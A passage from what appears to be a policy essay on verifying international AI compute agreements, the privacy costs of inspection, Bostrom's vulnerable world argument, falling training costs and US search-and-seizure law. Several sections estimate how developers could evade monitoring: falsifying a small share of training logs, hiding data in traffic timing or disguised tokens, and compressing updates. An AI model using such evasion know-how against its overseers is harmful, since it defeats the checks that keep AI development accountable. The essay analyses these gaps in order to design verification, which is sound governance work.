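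*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) sets out the weaknesses. Everyone has to trust the company that designed the chip and looks after the keys, so China would have to believe that Nvidia will never help Washington forge a signature. Present versions also give limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically open the machine, so inspectors would need enclosures that at least record tampering. These versions are also generally impractical for large-scale work with the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

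In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple want to build such features into future AI chips and use them to block violations as well as report them. Verification would then be partly a means of control, with some of the dangers of the kill switches discussed earlier. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any tool that both reports and blocks violations, and suggest that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action.

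### Recording network traffic

Network taps do not require new AI chips. A tap copies the data passing along a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes how an inspector could use one without reading the data:

1. The developer declares what its chips are doing.
2. The tap records the time and address information of each message, calculates a hash of the contents, and sends only these to the inspector's log.
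3. The developer keeps the contents.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and asks for the matching contents. If the developer has altered them, the hashes will not match.

Even then, the inspector does not need to see the contents. Under the scheme in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the developer puts them into a secure computer that gives the inspector an answer in an agreed form, such as "consistent with the declaration". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) would apply the method to every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. Since neither side trusts the other's electronics, each can repeat the calculations on its own equipment and compare results. The developer can also monitor what the tap sends, to make sure that the inspector receives nothing extra.

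The cost depends on where the taps go. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre, where it connects to the outside world, would add less than 0.01 per cent to its cost, or under $3.8 million for a one-gigawatt data centre costing $38 billion. Taps on the much faster optical connections inside would add about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $76 million to $570 million for the same data centre. Similar devices already handle trading data at the German stock exchange. But many short connections between chips are copper, which a simple optical splitter cannot tap, and Cankaya expects suitable devices to be at least a year from manufacture. A cheat could also hide messages in the timing of harmless-looking traffic.

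The inspector can check some rules without seeing the traffic. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge updates to its weights, while chips that answer users mostly send text. Plan A would therefore remove the fast connections between racks of chips that do only inference, and limit the speed of the remaining connections. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one update to a trillion weights, at a byte each, would take about 28 hours. The inspector would need to know only how the building is wired and how fast data can leave each rack. A determined developer could partly get around the limit by compressing its updates and sending them less often. If it sent one update for every five minutes of computation, and compressed each from four terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, each would take 45 minutes to send. Training would still be possible, but about ten times slower, which is a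 serious handicap.

### Re-running a sample

An inspector can check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. For each segment, it logs the starting weights, the code, the data and the final weights, and it gives the inspector hashes of the whole log. After receiving the hashes, the inspector chooses some segments at random and runs them again on a separate computer. If the log is accurate, each repeat should produce the logged final weights.

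Suppose 5 per cent of the segments are false and the inspector re-runs 60. Each has a 95 per cent chance of being honest, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.046 = about 95 per cent

If the run cost $140 million and had 10,000 equal segments, repeating 60 of them would cost about $840,000, or 0.6 per cent of the total. A run ten times as long would need no more repeats to have about the same chance of catching a false segment, provided the same share of its segments were false.

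This calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict or influence the choice of segments, and that the inspector always detects a false segment when repeating it. If the inspector detects only half of the false segments, the chance of catching the developer falls to 78 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the log is complete. Repeating segments cannot reveal a second training run that the developer never logged, so Baker and colleagues would also use power meters and similar sensors to look for unexplained computing.

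The share of false segments matters most. The next table shows how much computing a developer could hide in the log of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

| False segments | Hidden computing | Chance that 60 re-runs find one | Re-runs needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 95 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 10²⁴ FLOP | 45 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10²³ FLOP | 6 per cent | 2,995 |

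Sixty re-runs would probably expose a secret general-purpose model trained with half the compute of the EU's threshold. They would almost certainly miss a secret DNA model trained at the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. To catch such models, an inspector would need far more re-runs or a different method.

Honest developers can fail the test as well. Chips often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and rounding then makes the results differ. If 1 per cent of honest segments failed to match for this reason, an inspector who re-ran 60 would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Developers can make their software repeatable, which reportedly slows it by around 5 per cent, or the inspector can tolerate small differences and risk missing a clever forgery. Even a perfect match proves only that the log is accurate, so somebody still has to decide whether the training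 it describes was dangerous.

The computer that repeats the work needs access to the developer's secrets, and it might leak them if it belongs to the inspector. If the developer isolates it so that only 1,000 bits a second can escape, this protects weights much better than code, as does Plan A's limit on data leaving its development centres. A trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a million-line program would take under four days, and a thousand-word conversation less than a minute.

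### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

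A developer could use the same principle to prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. It would first give the inspector a cryptographic commitment, similar to a hash, that fixes the weights. It would then prove mathematically that running those weights on a given input produced the answer. The inspector could check the proof without trusting anyone's chips or holding any secrets that might leak.

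The obstacle is that proofs take so much computing, about a million times as much as the work itself in early trials on small models. Proving only a sample of the work makes this more manageable. A data centre that set aside 0.1 per cent of its computing for proofs could prove one in every billion tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces. A developer that disguised secret data as ordinary answers could send about three billion false tokens before it had a 95 per cent chance of being caught. At two bytes each, those tokens would carry 6 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of a trillion-weight model.

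But the proof for a token may also have to cover everything earlier in the conversation. With 10,000 earlier tokens, it would take 10,000 times the resources, and the developer could send 60 terabytes, enough for 60 copies of the model. Cryptographers are working on more efficient proofs. For now, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends checking evidence on isolated computers and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature.

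### Asking the people who know

A secret training run needs engineers, and any of them might report it. If 100 employees knew about a violation and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did so would be 87 per cent. With only ten employees, it would be 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and in practice the decisions are not independent, because a state that threatens informers' families makes all the employees less likely to report. Countries would have to give employees a safe way to report to foreign inspectors, which some governments would regard as spying.

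These methods intrude most on the privacy of the people concerned. An interviewer may ask about an engineer's opinions, which a hash does not reveal. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to be confidential and narrow in scope. They say better lie detectors could make interviews more useful, but warn that people could abuse them. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one of Plan A's authors lists open-source lie detectors among the developments that would better prepare the world for superintelligence. A reliable lie detector would also be very useful to a government looking for disloyal citizens, even if its design were public.

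### From watching developers to watching users

The cheapest place to tap a data centre that serves a chatbot is at the edge of its network, but according to Cankaya the traffic there includes users' prompts and the answers to them. A system designed to watch a few companies could therefore watch everyone who uses their products.

The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn objects that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would give governments access to almost everything. The plan would make nearly all AI inference accessible to governments as readable text, through taps on optical cables. The AI Futures Project also expects most of the economy and much of daily life to depend on AI, which people would use to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. 1a3orn compares this access to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

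Hashes answer part of the objection, because a tap that sends out only hashes does not show an inspector what anyone wrote. But a device that has to read a message to calculate its hash could also copy the message. The safeguards described above let the developer and the inspector watch each other, so the developer would notice if a tap began to send out more than it should, but users would not. If a government ordered the developer to cooperate and keep quiet, the arrangement would still protect the developer's trade secrets from a foreign rival, but it would not protect users' privacy.

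Plan A's main protection for users is zero data retention, which means that a provider keeps no record of requests and answers. By 1a3orn's account, the plan limits it as follows:

| Type of inference | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001 per cent |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1 per cent |
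| No such protection | 100 billion | 99.9 per cent |

The percentages are tiny, but the plan assumes vastly more computing than exists today. The cap for the probabilistic version, which presumably keeps only a random sample of conversations, is more than six times the world total in January 2026. Under that cap, people could probably have as many private conversations as they have now, though 1a3orn says that only comparatively weak models would qualify. The strict guarantee would cover less than 1 per cent of the January total.

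The caps follow partly from how verification works. If an inspector may challenge a hash next month, the developer needs to keep the contents until then, and a provider that deletes everything has nothing to show. Keeping a random sample is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to catch large violations. Suppose a provider kept one message in a million, chosen in a way it could not predict, and deleted the rest. Someone who sent a thousand messages a year would have about a 0.1 per cent chance that any were kept. Secret training that produced billions of messages would still leave thousands in the sample.

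Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that surveillance would probably be worse without it. More companies in more countries would then have frontier AI, he argued, whereas the plan's research transparency would make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. He thought Plan S, a much longer halt, was the only alternative in the scenario that could plausibly be less frightening in this respect. He also conceded that Plan A would "still work OK" with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention, and without its ban on new open-weight models. If he is right, the plan's supporters could raise its low caps without weakening it much.

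Another participant asked what would change, since the American government can already, in theory, get at conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers. He expected companies with similar models to compete on privacy, and European governments to check that their neighbours were not reading their traffic. 1a3orn doubted that governments would extend such protection to foreigners, and argued that open-weight models matter even to people who never use them, because a medium-sized firm can run one on its own servers and anyone who begins to fear the state can switch to it. Encrypted messaging is valuable to people who do not yet need it for much the same reason. According to a further reply, the law now requires the government to ask a company for records and give a reason, which it can get round only by lying to the company. With a tap in the building, it would no longer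 have to ask. That difference is important, though it would be smaller if only a court order could unlock the tap. Whether governments would keep such a safeguard once they had the equipment would depend on official discretion.

### What companies already do

AI companies already read some conversations. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over posts about gun violence months before that user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. According to a news account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and some thought the posts signaled real violence. Company leaders decided not to, because the posts did not meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan to cause serious physical harm. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa to discuss when they should pass such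 material to the police.

Alexander concludes that the surveillance people fear from Plan A is already here, and that only something like Plan A, with its zero data retention, will end it. The first claim is partly right. Strangers could inspect users' conversations under a threshold that no legislature had set. But a company that can ban users has much less power over them than a state that can arrest them, and in this case the police learned nothing beforehand. The second claim is too strong. A legislature could require zero data retention for chatbots without regulating chips, and if 1a3orn's figures are right, Plan A would fully guarantee it for very little of the world's AI.

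The Canadian case shows a drawback of zero data retention. A provider that kept nothing could still use a program to refuse a dangerous request as it arrived, but its staff could not review months of messages and notice a pattern. People who think OpenAI should have called the police are asking for providers to keep more data and for staff to read more of it. After a killing, there will usually be pressure for both, whether or not governments ever verify an agreement about chips.

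Rules against misuse may be enforceable with less reading than this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft agreement for a halt, counts the loss of privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail. Its paper *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests enforcing the rules with sealed areas of chips, known as trusted execution environments. A chip could prove that every request went through an approved safety filter, and the inspector would check the filter instead of the chats. The filter would still examine every message and make mistakes, but a wrongly refused user would lose an answer without coming to the attention of the police. The scheme would stop protecting privacy if someone added an instruction to report the user.

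How much verification intrudes on users depends mainly on the rule that officials want to enforce. They can check for a large secret training run with power readings, wiring limits and a tiny random sample of traffic, because such a run involves a great deal of computing at once. A single person planning an attack may send only a few messages, which a small sample won't reliably include, so anyone who wants to catch that person has to screen every conversation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents its system as suitable for both kinds of rule, from telling training and inference apart to checking that nobody uses a model for a forbidden purpose. A law authorising such equipment could limit it to detecting large training runs, and require new legislation before anyone used it to monitor how people use models.

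## How far monitoring must reach as powerful AI gets cheaper

Governments can monitor AI lightly today because a large training run needs thousands of chips, which few organisations can afford. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If people could one day train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips, or on one, officials would have to watch far more people to know who was building such models. So a critic can accept that chip registers are harmless now and still expect them to grow into a surveillance state.

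### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument about technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one by luck, and we cannot put a ball back because we cannot un-invent a technology.

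Nuclear weapons were a "grey ball", a harmful invention but not one that destroys civilization by default, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In his story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s and tries to keep it secret. The American government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the destruction of the first few cities would lead to police raids on homes, paid informers and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials.

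His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its policing, its global governance or both. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. For cases like the easy nuclear bomb, the argument for surveillance runs as follows:

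1. Technological development will at some point give individuals or small groups an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. In any large population, a few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. The threat of punishment does not stop such people, and governments cannot keep the knowledge and materials from them for long.
4. The state must therefore catch them before they act, which requires it to watch everyone closely.
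5. A single country that refused to do this would endanger all the others, so some global authority must be able to compel it.

The second premise requires very few people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide, and a few hundred of them could ruin civilisation if each destroyed a city. Halving the residual would help little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster with a new technology. If the number needed could lie anywhere within a range of three to six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, halving the residual would prevent the disaster in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases, because it covers just 0.3 of one order of magnitude. This matches Bostrom's own rough figure.

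Whether the third premise holds depends on the technology. It holds for glass and batteries, which are everywhere. Bostrom agrees that restricting access to materials and equipment can work well when they are scarce, as AI chips are now.

He illustrates the fourth step with a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. Everyone wears one around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously send encrypted video and sound to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places where enough other sensors are installed. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officials for abuse.

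Bostrom says that if the price of the tags fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could wear them for less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not estimate what the tags would cost now. He thinks the system could pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, but these figures don't include what people would lose by living under it.

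### Objections to Bostrom

The economist Bryan Caplan had warned of the opposite danger eleven years earlier, in a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited. Quoting the chapter on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He found it especially frightening that exaggerated fears of doomsday could lead to this outcome by becoming the justification for a world government.

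Caplan had argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian regimes have not lasted long, either because a leader died and his successors relaxed the system, as after Stalin and Mao, or because other countries defeated the regime, as in Hitler's case. He also argued that to keep up with freer rivals, such regimes have to let their future leaders see the outside world, which weakens those leaders' faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so Bostrom's fifth step could remove one of the main checks on tyranny, and his tags could help rulers find out which potential successors had doubts.

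Caplan's 5 per cent is a guess, and he says he has never lost a night's sleep over this scenario. Someone who thinks an easy way to kill millions is much more likely than that could accept his estimate and still agree with Bostrom. But Caplan was estimating the risk in the world as it is. The risk would presumably be much higher if everyone already wore a freedom tag, and that higher risk is the one to compare with the danger the tags would prevent.

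Another economist, Robin Hanson, questions the evidence that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy, as they are for law. The lack of a trend doesn't refute Bostrom, since a black ball could come without warning, but people would be giving up a great deal of privacy to guard against a possibility they have little evidence for.

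Bostrom claims less than his critics sometimes suggest. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote", but a commenter objected that Bostrom goes on to discuss the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, but he doesn't judge whether the reasons against it are stronger. The reasons against that he mentions include that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone show that there is a better way. He would start with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and customer checks by their suppliers.

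Timing is a harder problem, because governments may have only hours or days to respond if someone posts a recipe for mass destruction online, while a system like the freedom tag would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could use it. That would help only while those parties remained independent, which is hard to guarantee for a system meant to last for generations.

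### Is AI this kind of technology?

Bostrom distinguishes technologies that let almost anyone cause mass destruction from those that give a few powerful actors a reason to cause it. He puts a race to build superintelligence in the second group, because the leading developer might release an unsafe system for fear that a more reckless rival would otherwise overtake it. For such cases he proposes effective global governance. He doubts that monitoring citizens would help, and notes that strong control at home has historically made wars between states bloodier. On his account, a race between a few AI companies gives governments a reason to monitor those companies and one another, but not the whole population.

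AI would come closer to the easy nuclear bomb if many people had a model that could help them kill millions. The danger depends on how much harm they could do and how hard it would be. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a single small nuclear bomb, and civilisation would probably survive. In another, the same team could make a germ that kills billions, and he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. A model that helps amateurs break into computers seems closer to the first example, especially as defenders can also use it to find flaws. A model that could guide amateurs through making a pandemic germ would be closer to the second, although they would still need a laboratory and materials, which governments can guard.

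### What falling costs do to a threshold

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and their data end before developers began to sell reasoning models. The rate could also rise if AI systems do more of the research. A threefold yearly fall is therefore a reasonable central case, and a sixfold fall is a fast one.

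If a model now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, an equally capable one would take this much in five years:

- Threefold fall: 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ = 10²⁶ ÷ 243 = about 4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Sixfold fall: 10²⁶ ÷ 6⁵ = 10²⁶ ÷ 7,776 = about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

The table uses the earlier assumptions about a 16-bit run on H100s at $2 an hour. Its last row divides the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in January 2026 by the number of chips in each run.

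| | Now | After five years, threefold fall | After five years, sixfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for a three-month run | 32,000 | 130 | 4 |
| Rent | $140 million | $570,000 | $18,000 |
| Most runs possible at once | 470 | 110,000 | 3.6 million |

If rents also fell by 30 per cent a year, the last two runs would cost about $96,000 and $3,000. A university department, a medium-sized company or a rich criminal gang could afford the first, and millions of households could afford the second. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), Heim guessed that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. A register of such customers would miss both runs.

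The last row is an upper limit, because most chips are busy with other work. If one group in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, the chance of having at least one such group would be about one in 2,000 with 470 groups, about 10 per cent with 110,000 and about 97 per cent with 3.6 million. These figures are only illustrative, since they apply Bostrom's guess about individuals to groups.

Governments may have more than five years before they must watch everyone. Grok 4 took about five times as much computing as the run in the table, and its release did not cause a catastrophe. The five years would begin when someone first trained a model capable of causing one. If that model took 10²⁸ FLOP and the computing needed fell threefold each year, matching it five years later would still take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $57 million in rented computing. Followers also have to learn the more efficient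 methods, and the leading companies have stopped publishing their latest algorithms.

Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training. Chip thresholds then offer little protection, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Open or stolen weights could spread a dangerous capability years before cheap training does.

Even without leaks, counting chips will probably stop being enough. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* suggests that in a decade or two a home computer might be able to train a dangerous model, and that tracking every such collection of chips would then be "both impractical and invasive". The calculation gives a similar timescale. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's useful speed could do about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in three months. Even if home computers did not improve, a run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink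 to that size in 11 to 12 years if the computation required fell threefold each year, and in about seven if it fell sixfold.

### The defenders' head start

Heim replies that the largest companies and governments should still have much better models than anyone working at home. They would reach each dangerous capability first and could use the time before it spread to prepare defences. The next table shows how long a follower would have to wait to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, assuming the follower trains its own.

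| Largest run the follower can afford | Rent at today's price | Delay, threefold fall | Delay, sixfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10²² FLOP | $14,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

A delay of two to eight years would be long enough to repair a lot of software or stockpile vaccines, but the actual delay may be much shorter because well-funded rivals follow closely and some publish their weights. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten guessed that open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If so, the head start over anyone with enough chips to run such a model is about a year or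 less.

A better model also doesn't guarantee a successful defence. Bostrom says there may be no adequate protection against some weapons, including nuclear ones. Some defences would also threaten liberty. Wiblin, interviewing Heim, imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch everything on the internet and step in, faster than any human could follow, when someone begins to do something dangerous. Heim thought the work might be more manual, but both found this vision more terrifying than reassuring. It would reduce the need to monitor chips by monitoring nearly everything people do online. Defences that make attacks less harmful, such as safer software, avoid that objection.

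### The draft halt agreement

Scher and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI expensive by stopping the research that makes it cheaper, and to set much lower thresholds than any present law. As an example, their draft sorts new training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and officials monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

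The ban begins at a hundredth of California's threshold, or about $1.4 million in rent. The duty to seek approval begins at about $14,000, which a graduate student might spend on a project. The hospital in the earlier example, whose X-ray model none of the other rules covered, would need permission unless it qualified for one of the draft's exceptions for safe, narrow uses.

The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. A firm with 20 H100s in an office would have to move some or submit to monitoring, even if it only used them to run an existing model. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using purchase records, compulsory reports, electricity data, inspections and whistleblower tips. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the monitored chips.

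Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the hardware limit supports the ban well. They would reach 10²² in only 18 days, so the limit does much less to enforce the duty to seek approval. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that size thresholds are weaker against training spread over many sites.

These thresholds would soon be too high if algorithms kept improving. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then in a little over four years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁶ does today. The draft therefore bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would gather intelligence on them, interview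 them and encourage whistleblowing. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, perhaps from an official list, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

These research restrictions would affect far fewer people than a freedom tag, but would intrude on their work much more than a chip register does. A list of approved methods would also reverse the usual rule that people may try anything the law does not forbid. The drafters cite limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents and want to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible. But AI research has many more peaceful uses than nerve gas research, and someone improving an ordinary program could discover a forbidden shortcut by accident.

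Liberals face an unpleasant choice. If research continues freely, hardware monitoring must cover more people or it will gradually stop working. If governments restrict research, they can leave most computer owners alone but must watch scientists, possibly for decades. The drafters admit that their agreement does not yet have the political support it needs, and that it would work less well if AI advanced much further before governments adopted it.

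### Open weights and home computers

Plan A's ban on new open-weight models after 2030 would apply to only a few companies. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that the main justification is that developers cannot keep safeguards on a model after releasing its weights. He adds that the ban might have little downside, because the best recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train. If a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, its owner may not want to give it away.

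The plan's duty to publish algorithms is meant to preserve some of the independence that open-weight models give their users, since any company with enough chips could then build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less optimistic. A government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish, or it could order foreign companies to block its citizens. A legislature that accepted this bargain would need to put the ban and the duty to publish in the same law.

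The ban would still help keep monitoring narrow. If anyone could download a catastrophic model, officials would have to watch the people running it, who might need only a few machines. Stopping a handful of companies from publishing such a model requires far less surveillance. But the case for a ban is much weaker for useful models that are not very dangerous, and a ban based on what models can do would spare more of them than a ban on all new open weights.

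Plan A would leave ordinary laptops and phones alone at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten argues that not even the Chinese government could do that secretly. Under Plan A, if production of consumer devices were heading for about twice the current level, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, governments could limit production with tradable permits, or manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

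Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence to own a laptop, and that the permits would work like a tax. Neither measure requires officials to record who owns which device. Buyers would still pay more or get a computer that couldn't do everything their old one could, and Alexander counts the temporary tax among the ways the plan would limit freedom.

The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent also assumes that training does not become much more efficient. If the computing power needed to train the same model fell threefold each year, 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of today's devices would be enough after five years. Plan A can be lenient about home computers only because it also limits progress in algorithms. If that limit failed, a cap on new devices would achieve little, because people would already own the hardware, as they already own the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story.

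## Legal limits on inspection and compelled disclosure

Officials have to get information by entering a building, demanding records or making somebody publish them, whether they are monitoring thirty companies or millions of computer owners. Liberal constitutions already restrict all three methods. The leading American cases concern a plumbing firm, a junkyard and some motels, but they apply fairly well to data centres.

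### Entering a business

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect the search to turn up such evidence.

In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The agency had picked the firm through its regular selection process, not because of a complaint. The owner refused to admit the inspector without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court sided with the owner. But the warrant it required is easy to get. The agency only has to show a judge that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, even if it doesn't suspect a violation, and the judge can issue the warrant without telling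 the company.

This would suit the surprise inspections that Rehman wants for exported chips, if Congress adopted them for American data centres. An agency could pick registered sites at random, show a judge the result and arrive unannounced. The judge would have little to decide, but officials could no longer single out a firm because its owner had criticised the government.

The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had walked into a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and checked its cars and parts against a list of stolen vehicles. The Court allowed it, on three conditions:

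1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute tells owners what to expect and limits when, where and what officials may inspect.

The Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. The city could still require hotels to keep the registers.

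Frontier AI might become the fifth industry that the Supreme Court treats as closely regulated, and so open to inspection without a warrant. The *Patel* majority asked whether the business itself poses a clear and significant risk to the public. That would be hard to show for a data centre that hosts payrolls and shop websites, but a law confined to the largest training sites would have a better chance. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court remarked that a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power need not have a long history of regulation before officials may inspect it without a warrant. The second *Burger* condition, that warrantless inspection be necessary, would still be a problem because an agency that can get a warrant in secret could rarely meet it.

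### Records that another company holds

Officials can often avoid entering a building by asking a company for its records about somebody else. Under the Court's third-party doctrine, developed in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for a case in which police had obtained seven days of a suspect's locations from his phone network.

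In June 2026, the US Supreme Court extended that exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which made Google search its users' location records for phones near the bank. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then further data on nine, and finally three names. The government argued that obtaining about two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The majority disagreed and compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

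That comparison probably helps chatbot users. Police already seek their conversation histories, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* discusses. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) argues that the ruling lays the groundwork for protecting many kinds of personal data in the cloud, although the third-party doctrine survives. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the same reasoning could cover a customer's Amazon purchases. If it did, it might also cover a record of how many chip-hours a customer has rented.

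A geofence warrant also resembles a compute threshold, because both involve searching many people's records to find somebody whose name officials do not know. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was specific enough. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. Google has since moved the location records to users' own devices and says it can no longer answer these warrants. A cloud company could likewise avoid a demand by keeping fewer records, unless a law required it to keep them.

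The table applies the cases to three requests that an AI regulator might make.

| | A cloud customer's total compute | Its encrypted training data | An unannounced data-centre visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Barlow's* | Matters only if officials enter the site to get the figure | A warrant to inspect the building would not by itself let officials read customers' files | Needs consent or a warrant, which a neutral selection plan can justify |
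| *Burger* | Little use, since the provider can send the figure | Very unlikely to allow it | Could remove the need for a warrant, if courts accept that frontier training is closely regulated |
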